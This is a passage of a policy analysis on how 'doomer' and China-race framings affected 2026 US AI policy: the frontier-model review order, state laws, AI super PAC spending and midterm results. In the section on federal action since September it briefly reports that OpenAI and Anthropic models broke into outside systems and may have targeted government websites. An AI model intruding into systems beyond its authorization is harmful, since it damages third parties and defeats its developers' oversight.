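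These officials were worried about banks, hospitals and power companies, and about one model in particular. No one had needed to persuade them that AI might cause human extinction. The Week's *AI* lists the arrival of Mythos first among three causes of the shift. Safety advocates had been asking for testing before release since 2023, and the White House took up the idea within weeks of a demonstration.

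### The order that Trump did not sign

The planned order would have let companies voluntarily give the government early access to their most capable models, for up to 90 days, so that officials could look for security risks. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for it. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 in front of technology executives, but he called off the ceremony when some of them were already on their way to Washington.

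Sacks had left his post in March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly said he would not oppose it. He then changed his position and called Trump. According to Politico's reporting, which Kahn and others relay, he made three objections:

- Voluntary review would work as a licensing system in practice and slow down new models.
- A later administration could make it mandatory.
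- Slower American companies would give China an advantage.

That same day, Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. "We're leading China," he said, adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Across the six episodes, this is the clearest case of a decision-maker repeating an argument soon after hearing it.

The word "doomer" also appears in accounts of the decision. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quoted an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, who said that Trump "just hates regulation", that Sacks also hated the order, and that it was "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the remark about doomers to Sacks, but the Axios report does not support this. The Axios report shows that somebody close to the talks thought in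 these terms, but not that anyone used the word to persuade the president.

It is also uncertain who called Trump before he declined to sign the order. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, helped Sacks change Trump's mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* includes their denials. Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, but nobody seems to dispute that Sacks called.

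### What changed between the draft and the signed order

On June 2, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order with the same title. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the May draft in full, so readers can compare it with the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

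| Provision | May draft | Order of June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long the government has a model before other trusted partners get it | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Not authorized | Not authorized, in the same words |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Commerce Department's part | Officials consult the head of its standards institute | They consult the commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |

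These are the only differences apart from small changes of wording. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, likewise finds two notable differences: the shorter window and the commerce secretary's new role.

The comparison reduces the credit Sacks can claim for the final text. In Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source said that Sacks had secured the 30-day window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models, and that he and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council had pushed for the language against mandatory licensing. But the draft Trump refused to sign already had that language, was voluntary and applied only to "covered frontier models". Sacks may have won those points earlier in the negotiations, but only the shorter window came after his call.

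Sacks also wrote on X that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models that were a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not to minor updates. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes the post. Neither text contains this limit, and both let the NSA director set the threshold. The director could follow the understanding Sacks described or set a stricter rule.

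The cut from 90 days to 30 was still a real concession. Some companies had asked for 14 days, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying their releases. A company that already spends a month on final tests can run a 30-day review at the same time, while a 90-day review could delay its release by two months.

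The shorter window also makes the government's job easier. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had qualified for review and come out at even intervals, officials would have had about six models under review at any time with a 90-day window, and about two with a 30-day window.

### The argument or the phone call?

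It is difficult to say how much Sacks's argument about China and his direct access to Trump each contributed to the outcome. The timing suggests that access mattered more. Officials had negotiated the order for weeks and had all known the argument for much longer, whereas Sacks's call to Trump was new on the eve of the signing. One official told reporters that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it".

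People without that kind of access had much less success. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters sent Trump an open letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored testing before release and 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but other surveys also found support for regulation. Trump adopted neither mandatory testing nor a power to block models.

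Access to the president doesn't by itself explain what happened next. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the proposal. All three could reach the president at least as easily as Sacks could. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Sacks joined the decisive White House meeting on June 1 by phone. Trump approved the order that night, after concluding that enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

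By signing the compromise, Trump acted as though he believed the objection that reviews were too slow to keep ahead of China, but did not believe or did not care about the objection that only doomers wanted them. A shorter review addresses the concern about speed, but if the danger is imaginary, a 30-day review is as pointless as a 90-day one.

Even so, Trump may not have needed persuading about speed. Basu notes that Sacks had helped build Trump's AI agenda around the race with China from the start, so Trump could have given the same reason without the call. Semafor's sources said the industry's campaign worked because Musk and others could appeal to accelerationists at the National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office.

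Some of what happened has other explanations. Gizmodo relays a report that Trump canceled because some chief executives could not attend the ceremony, which might explain a postponement but not a shorter review. Agencies were also fighting over who should test models, and the Commerce Department was trying to keep the role from the intelligence agencies. That dispute probably explains why the final text mentions the commerce secretary.

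The evidence doesn't support assigning an exact share to each cause, but the order of events suggests that access stopped the first signing and that the argument about speed shaped the compromise.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and Vance's former counsel, said Sacks had "won the battle" of delay but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that accelerationists "still rule the roost" and that Mythos had done little to change policy.

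They are measuring from different starting points. Accelerationists gained 60 days compared with the May draft and nearly everything compared with the licensing system Hassett had floated, though they already had most of that before Sacks called. CSIS also doubts that the order will change what companies do, since most of the major developers had already agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models before release.

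Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the order was "a rehash" of proposals including Biden's from 2023. If he is right, the accelerationist view of regulation delayed the government by about 16 months, from January 2025 to June 2026, and left it with a weaker version of what it had before.

### Ten days later

On June 12 the administration issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a much more forceful step than a 90-day review. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the directive forced Anthropic to cut off access abruptly, and warns that foreign customers might conclude they should not depend on American AI. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s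 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The June order did not prevent this. Its licensing clause states only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory system, so the government could still use its powers under other laws.

According to The Next Web (2026), the government again acted after a well-placed person intervened, this time Amazon's chief executive, who had raised security concerns with Bessent. Hostility toward Anthropic may also have played a part. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, described a "vibe shift" in which the administration's first priority seemed to be "taking down Anthropic".

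Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this when Trump canceled the first signing. They acknowledged that a 90-day wait had real drawbacks, but argued that without settled rules the government would improvise under pressure and go too far. Executives at frontier companies came to a similar view and told a news outlet that improvised oversight had hurt them more than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Within two weeks, companies that had fought a voluntary review because it might become licensing were dealing with a government that could shut off a model by sending a letter.

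The voluntary framework survived. The administration completed it during the summer, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported.

### Federal action since September 2026

Since Trump's "hoax" remark of September 14, the federal government has still treated advanced AI as dangerous in some of its actions but not in others.

A few days after the remark, Trump announced a new AI czar post. Basu lists Chamath Palihapitiya, one of Sacks's co-hosts on *All-In*, among the rumored candidates. Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council, on which Andreessen and Zuckerberg also sit. These appointments would keep accelerationists close to the president whatever arguments they make, so they are better evidence of accelerationists' access than of their framings' effect on policy.

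On September 29 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, which is also the approach accelerationists favor. But the order suggests that the administration did not think the whole danger was invented, as it had said two weeks earlier. Obvious explanations for the order include Jacob Coxon's resignation, the public alarm that followed, and the companies' own disclosures, such as OpenAI's statement in September that its models may have targeted government websites.

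Congress has meanwhile considered preemption again. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state laws, according to Pillsbury. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked state laws without setting a federal standard. Congress was still working on an approach in the autumn, when Anthropic circulated its own bill.

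The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as part of an inquiry it began over the summer. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, which suggests it is examining whether the companies did too little about safety.

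Neither framing explains the FTC's inquiries well. Someone who believed AI risk was a hoax would not start by collecting records of safety incidents, and someone worried only about China would not tie up two leading American companies in litigation. The incidents are a simpler explanation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models broke into outside systems. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible explanation, although it fits OpenAI less well. The commission is relying on existing law, which Andreessen recommended in place of new rules.

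### What a test of decisions can miss

A framing could influence policy before anyone writes a draft, by making some options seem unthinkable. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make this kind of argument in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compare three texts: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the danger of superintelligence, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on the harm AI does to marginalized communities. For each text, they ask what future it describes, whom it favors, what role it gives to technology, and how much control it leaves to people.

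They find that all three treat the future of AI as nearly fixed unless people adopt the authors' remedy, whether a worldwide off switch, free markets or community control. They also point to similar thinking in official policy. Biden's 2023 order, for example, used computing power as a measure of danger, and a January 2025 order by Trump described AI as a contest for global leadership.

This is a useful description, but it doesn't show that the texts influenced the policies. A single document represents each camp, and a manifesto and an executive order could resemble each other because their authors read the same newspapers or wanted the same donors. American policy changed direction in January 2025 because a different president took office, and Andreessen's manifesto had already been available for 15 months by then. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know how such ideas reach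 policymakers, and suggest that later researchers interview the people involved.

Their idea draws attention to an earlier decision that a search for last-minute changes to the June order would miss. The May draft disclaimed any mandatory licensing before Sacks called and while officials were alarmed about Mythos, so somebody had already decided that compulsory review was out of the question or would not survive. Frazier and Rozenshtein observe that voluntary cooperation had become the most this administration would seek, rather than the minimum. If the accelerationist framing had a large effect on the order, it was probably through that earlier decision. Memos and earlier drafts from late April and early May could confirm this.

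### Does the insult work in Washington?

These decisions only modestly support Jasmine Sun's claim that "doomer" is an extremely effective insult in Washington. Newsom acknowledged the risk of catastrophe when he vetoed SB 1047. The White House removed the accusation of fear-mongering from the December order but kept the policy. An unnamed source used the word "doomer" to explain why Trump canceled the signing in May, but Trump then signed nearly the same order.

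The competition argument has a better record, though also an uneven one. Its advocates lost in the Senate in 2025 and failed to stop three states from passing frontier AI laws. They had the most success in the White House, where they had access to the president and he already believed the argument.

Sun could still be right about effects that don't appear in legal texts. A congressional aide who fears ridicule may never propose a bill, and Basu reports that people inside AI labs worry that warnings about catastrophe will come to sound like opposition to Trump. Interviews with aides and officials could test for such effects. The public record of the six episodes mostly points to other causes.

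| Episode | Framing opponents used | Stated reason | Outcome | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Imaginary risk; harm to start-ups and innovation | The bill covered only the largest models; possible harm to innovation | Bill failed | Lobbying by companies and members of Congress; the industry's weight in California |
| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | A patchwork of state laws would help China | States must be able to protect children and privacy | Moratorium removed, 99 to 1 | States' rights; pressure from governors and attorneys general; collapse of a compromise |
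| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, September and December 2025 | Harm to innovation; patchwork of state laws | Safety alongside a growing industry; a shared state standard | Both passed, as milder disclosure laws | Expert advice; Anthropic's support in California; lobbying over the terms |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | "Fear-based regulatory capture"; the race with China | American companies need freedom to win the race | Order signed without the accusation | Sacks's position in the White House; Congress's failure to act |
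| Order on frontier models, May and June 2026 | Delay would help China; "something doomers wanted" | Protecting the lead over China, then cybersecurity | Signed after a delay, with review cut from 90 days to 30 | Sacks's access to Trump; Mythos; disputes between agencies |
| Federal action since September 2026 | AI risk as a hoax; the race with China | Working with companies instead of regulating them | New order and accord; FTC inquiries; preemption still under discussion | Coxon's resignation; security incidents; the quarrel with Anthropic |

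## Do these framings move voters?

A framing that doesn't persuade officials could still influence them by winning or losing votes. The congressional elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which groups on both sides of the argument over AI rules spent tens of millions of dollars. The results could show whether the "doomer" label or talk of a race with China moves voters only if the advertisements used those framings and candidates did better or worse than expected for their party and district.

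### Two networks and their populist rivals

Accelerationists put most of their election money into Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. The network announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists its largest donors as Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Joe Lonsdale, who once praised e/acc as a counterforce to doomers, is another backer. The network wants a single, light federal law that overrides state AI laws. It supports Republicans through a committee named American Mission and Democrats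 through another named Think Big.

Leading the Future borrowed its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake built a huge fund, used it to punish candidates who favored rules it opposed, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. NOTUS reports that crypto groups spent more than $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The threat can work even if no ads run, because a politician who expects millions of dollars in attack ads may decide not to regulate AI.

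Public First, the rival network, wants to remove that fear. One of its leaders, former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to know they could discuss AI policy without "the Death Star" turning up at their door. According to Texas Tribune (2026), the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. These demands are much closer to a disclosure rule than to a pause in AI development.

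Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, although such a gift can free other donors' money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own.

AI populists have smaller groups of their own. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and from unions of teachers and professors. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups attack candidates they consider too close to the industry, and Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic".

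By Gage's count, accelerationist super PACs spent $27.9 million on the elections, less than the $44.4 million that safety and populist groups spent together. The accelerationist side included Leading the Future, which looked like the richest participant.

### Why the totals differ

News reports gave totals from $43 million to $250 million for the same elections. The totals cover different groups and periods.

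| Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs in congressional races, up to June 2026 | Michigan Public |
| $50.7 million | The two main networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, primaries and general election, up to November 6 | Gage |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate contests | Stan |
| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together | White |

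*An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) cites the campaign finance group OpenSecrets for the earliest figure. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes $170 million of the largest figure to cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is close to the $79 million that *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes from White's database.

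The remaining gap between $72.3 million and $79 million probably comes from different lists of groups and different cutoff dates. Estimates for single races also vary. For one Senate candidate in South Carolina, Gage found $3.2 million in federal filings and $4.8 million in press reports.

Fundraising totals are even larger. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its main committee had reported only $75.5 million by the end of March, and affiliated nonprofits may account for some of the difference. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

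Leading the Future's main committee had spent $24.4 million by the end of March but had bought no advertisements for or against candidates. It sent money to affiliates such as American Mission, which bought the advertisements, so adding the committees' spending together would count the same dollars twice.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assemblymember Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, so defeating him was a way to warn other legislators against similar bills. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

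Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the contest slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of their spending on primaries nationwide. He suggests the contest may have led the industry to keep a lower profile afterward.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost, but that isn't good evidence that voters rejected AI regulation. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and the losing side had almost twice as much money. The best-known attack on Bores was about his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), rather than his views on AI. CNN's Wright describes the advertisement, in which the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Lonsdale, one of the network's backers, co-founded Palantir.

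A voter who turned against Bores because of that advertisement was objecting to deportations. Leading the Future evidently decided that Manhattan Democrats would care more about ICE than about innovation or China. That was probably sensible, but it means the primary tested a different argument from the ones accelerationists make in Washington.

Other politicians may still have learned from it that sponsoring an AI bill could bring $8 million in attacks and $15 million in support.

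### What the advertisements said

The Texas Tribune found that most of the networks' advertisements in the state's spring primaries did not mention AI. The committees' names did not reveal their focus on AI either. For example, Public First's Democratic arm is called Jobs and Democracy PAC, and its Republican arm is called Defending Our Values.

American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer from Austin, called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its only reference to technology was a line about American investment to "defeat China". The committee spent about $747,000 to help Gober and paid for nearly half of the advertising on his side. He won the nomination, but voters could have liked the advertisement for many reasons besides China. Another American Mission advertisement promised that Jessica Steinmann would "promote and advance American innovation",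 support the police and make life more affordable.

The messages outside Texas were just as general. ArcaMax quotes one that used President Trump's words to praise Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that praised Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, for "standing up to big pharma".

The competition argument was easier to find on candidates' websites. Steinmann promised to cut regulation so that America could dominate China in AI. Jace Yarbrough, whom American Mission also supported, told the Texas Tribune that limits on energy production would give China the advantage. But candidates supported by the opposing network, Public First, talked about China too. Colin Allred, a Democrat, wanted to win the AI race through export controls on chips, and Alex Mealer, a Republican, wanted American dominance in AI along with safeguards. Votes for or against these candidates therefore don't show what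 voters think about the race with China.

One advertisement in the general election came closer to the arguments people make in Washington. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative pro-AI group, promoted the technology in Kansas and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Senator Roger Marshall, whom the group wanted to help, lost his seat. But AI groups spent only $81,000 to support him, and Republicans lost Senate seats in many states that night.

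None of the advertisements quoted in these reports uses the word "doomer". Campaign professionals usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so the omission is weak evidence that the word, and AI in general, did not look promising to them. It does not show how voters would have responded to the word.

### November's results

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. The two networks supported candidates in both parties, which makes it possible to compare the effect of party with the effect of a network's views on AI.

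| Network | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat, Florida); many candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham (South Carolina), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), all Republicans |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California), all Democrats; Pete Ricketts (Republican, Nebraska) | Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida), all Republicans |

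Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Every Democrat in the table won, and every Republican outside a safe seat lost except Ricketts. In one Florida district, Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Singer, a Republican backed by Public First. If voters had been choosing between light and strict AI rules, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future, but there is little sign that they did.

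Some of the money went to primaries, so general election voters may not have seen the advertisements. Public First spent $960,000 to help Marques win his primary, and Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Buckhout in hers. White therefore lists Buckhout's race as a mixed result, while Gage counts it among Leading the Future's three losses in competitive races.

Graham's defeat was the largest of those. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes advertisements that portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet, more interested in promoting his data center than in lowering living expenses. Leading the Future's money helped make the nickname plausible, but the attack, which did not mention extinction, also drew on Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living.

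The populist groups had the best record. All six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Gage counts this as 11 out of 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so there were ten different candidates. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. If each of the nine had a 90 percent chance of losing anyway, and the races were independent, there would be a 39 percent chance of all nine losing (0.9⁹). A national swing affects every race at once, which makes nine losses even more likely. The groups could also choose to oppose candidates who already looked weak.

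The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democratic congressman from California, so the Democratic wave cannot explain his loss. His defeat may be the best sign that opposition to AI money hurt a candidate, but it is only one race, and local issues could have decided it.

Newsweek found that the members of Congress most favorable to AI were the most likely to lose. It scored every member from 1, a skeptic, to 5, a booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats were known the day after the election were boosters. To show that their support for AI lost them votes, Newsweek would need to compare them with Republicans in similar districts who kept their seats. If most of the winners were boosters too, the 13 defeats would not be evidence that support for AI hurt candidates.

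Leading the Future mostly avoided contested races. Stan cites a report that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending over the whole cycle had gone to contested general election races. Supporting candidates who are certain to win may earn their gratitude, but it can't show that an argument persuades voters.

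### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say over data centers. On election day, 41 local measures in ten states dealt with them, and the industry lost 40. Mills gives the breakdown. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and they rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they turned down a proposed review requirement for data centers and other developments. (Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported two industry wins, but it was writing the day after the vote.)

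The 41 places were not a random sample. Almost 20 were in Ohio, and people are most likely to organize a vote where a company wants to build or opposition is already strong. But polls suggest that other communities would have voted similarly. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed an AI data center in their area. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found large majorities against local data centers nationally and in every Senate battleground, including most self-described Republicans.

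People objected to data centers because of electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's focus groups, some participants called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some wondered if the centers would increase surveillance. When he explained that data centers also support services such as navigation and Netflix, participants replied that those already seemed to work well.

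Few of these objections concern superintelligence, so the votes on these measures were not an endorsement of safety advocates' forecasts. A voter can oppose a data center without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and one who does fear extinction may still welcome the tax revenue. A local ban also does little to slow AI if the company builds in the next county.

The measures are more relevant to the competition argument. Trump had said that opposition to data centers pleased only China. Voters still opposed them in 40 of 41 contests, with little difference between Republican and Democratic areas, according to Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford. They apparently cared less about the national interest than about their own power bills. However, local campaigns may hardly have mentioned China, and a person can want America to win the race and still want the data centers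 built somewhere else.

### How much voters cared about AI

Polls seem to disagree about how important AI was in these elections.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% named AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove people's votes | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to people's votes | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

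The results are compatible because the questions were different. People asked to name a single top issue have to leave out everything else, but people asked only about data centers can call them a major factor along with prices, health care and Trump. Exit polls also include only people who voted, and mentioning a topic in a question makes it seem more important. CBS News also found that over half of voters called data centers a major factor, even though they were not the most crucial issue.

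Reason argues that the 3 percent figure is more impressive than it looks, because almost nobody would have given that answer in 2024. It adds that many voters named the cost of living, and that people worry about data centers mainly because they raise electricity prices. Some voters who answered "prices" might therefore have been thinking partly of data centers. This is plausible, but AI would then be one more source of anger about bills rather than a separate concern.

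The evidence that data centers changed votes is mixed. Democrats who took hard-line positions on the issue won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters in an exit poll commissioned by the environmental group Climate Power. Climate Power has an interest in that finding, though CBS News also found that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats.

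Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Democrats gained little by attacking data centers because Republicans had also turned against them. Campaigns may also have used the issue most in districts that were already hard to win. Before the election, strategists in both parties had complained that the message was performing poorly. Democrats still ran ads against data centers or technology companies in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

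Far more people fear AI than vote because of it. In *Politico*'s September poll, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80 percent supported AI safety even if it slowed development, and a Pew survey that found Democrats and Republicans equally concerned about the growing use of AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

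Jobs were a more personal worry. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Michigan and Texas, met young union members who were afraid for careers they had just begun. Others feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a skill that AI would make worthless. Mamo thought most voters he heard from felt that the world was moving faster and that they had less control over it, but weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing.

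Supporting AI rules is popular, but this pattern means it may not win politicians many votes. Opposing the rules may not lose many either, as long as voters have more urgent complaints. An organized group with money can then have more influence than the 80 percent, as the bargaining over Trump's frontier AI order suggests.

### How winners and losers explained the results

Leading the Future did not accept that voters had rejected its cause. It ended the elections with just over $20 million unspent and said, in a statement Gage quotes, that "2028 will show who actually cares". This reply has some merit, since the network could point to many supporters in the new Congress, including candidates it had helped through Republican primaries. Its spokesman had told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026).

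Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that the committees had always aimed to elect "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them, not to change anyone's mind. If so, the network never needed voters to like its views on AI, which would explain why its advertisements hardly mentioned those views. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute, expects the money to influence even legislators who didn't receive any, because they may fear angering the industry.

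There is now less reason for that fear. Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024 had made crypto money look dangerous, but he returned to the Senate in 2026 even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that October, before the election, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Stan quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." His network did back more winners in close races. But four of the five Republicans in the table lost, and the network lost the Bores race despite outspending its opponents. Its claim would be stronger if the Republicans it backed had won where others lost.

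Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, accepts that the public turned against them and calls the reaction a "moral panic", the term Andreessen used in 2023 for fears of AI. It also says it would be silly to attribute such a lopsided election to one issue. Mamo, whose party won, warned against reading the local votes as a national mandate, because some parts of the country want the investment.

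### Testing the arguments directly

Election results can't isolate the effect of an argument, because the candidates, the economy and the advertisements also vary. Researchers can isolate it with a survey experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction. They would randomly assign people to read different arguments, then ask everyone the same question about a specific rule. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the arguments.

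Hoes and Gilardi asked people how dangerous AI was. But someone can become more afraid of AI without supporting a particular law, perhaps because they distrust the government or expect China to ignore the law. The study did not test whether the "doomer" insult sways voters, because none of its headlines called anyone a doomer.

To test the effect of the word "doomer", researchers could write a short news item about a scientist who wants the government to test AI models before release. One group would read that "AI safety researchers" support the scientist, a second that "AI doomers" do, and a third would read no description of the supporters. If support for testing were lower in the second group than in the first, the third would show whether "doomer" had lowered it or "safety" had raised it. Similar items could say that the same rule would cause or prevent job losses, slower innovation or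 a Chinese lead.

Going by the Gallup figure, arguments against regulation have more room to change opinion than arguments for it. If 80 percent of people already support a rule, a frightening message can add at most 20 points, while a message about China could in principle remove 80. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent at the 0.05 significance level, a study would need about 1,100 people in each group. Comparing four arguments with no argument would therefore take about 5,500 people, not many more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their largest study.

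The result would be more useful if participants answered again some weeks later, since an effect that disappears within days won't decide an election. Some participants should also read arguments from both sides, as voters usually do in a campaign. A message about China might lower support for testing when people read it alone, but have no effect once they also read that the review takes 30 days.

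Legislators and their aides may be a more important audience than the public, though they would be harder to recruit for a study. A congressional aide who fears ridicule might care what accelerationists call an AI researcher, while most voters have no reason to.
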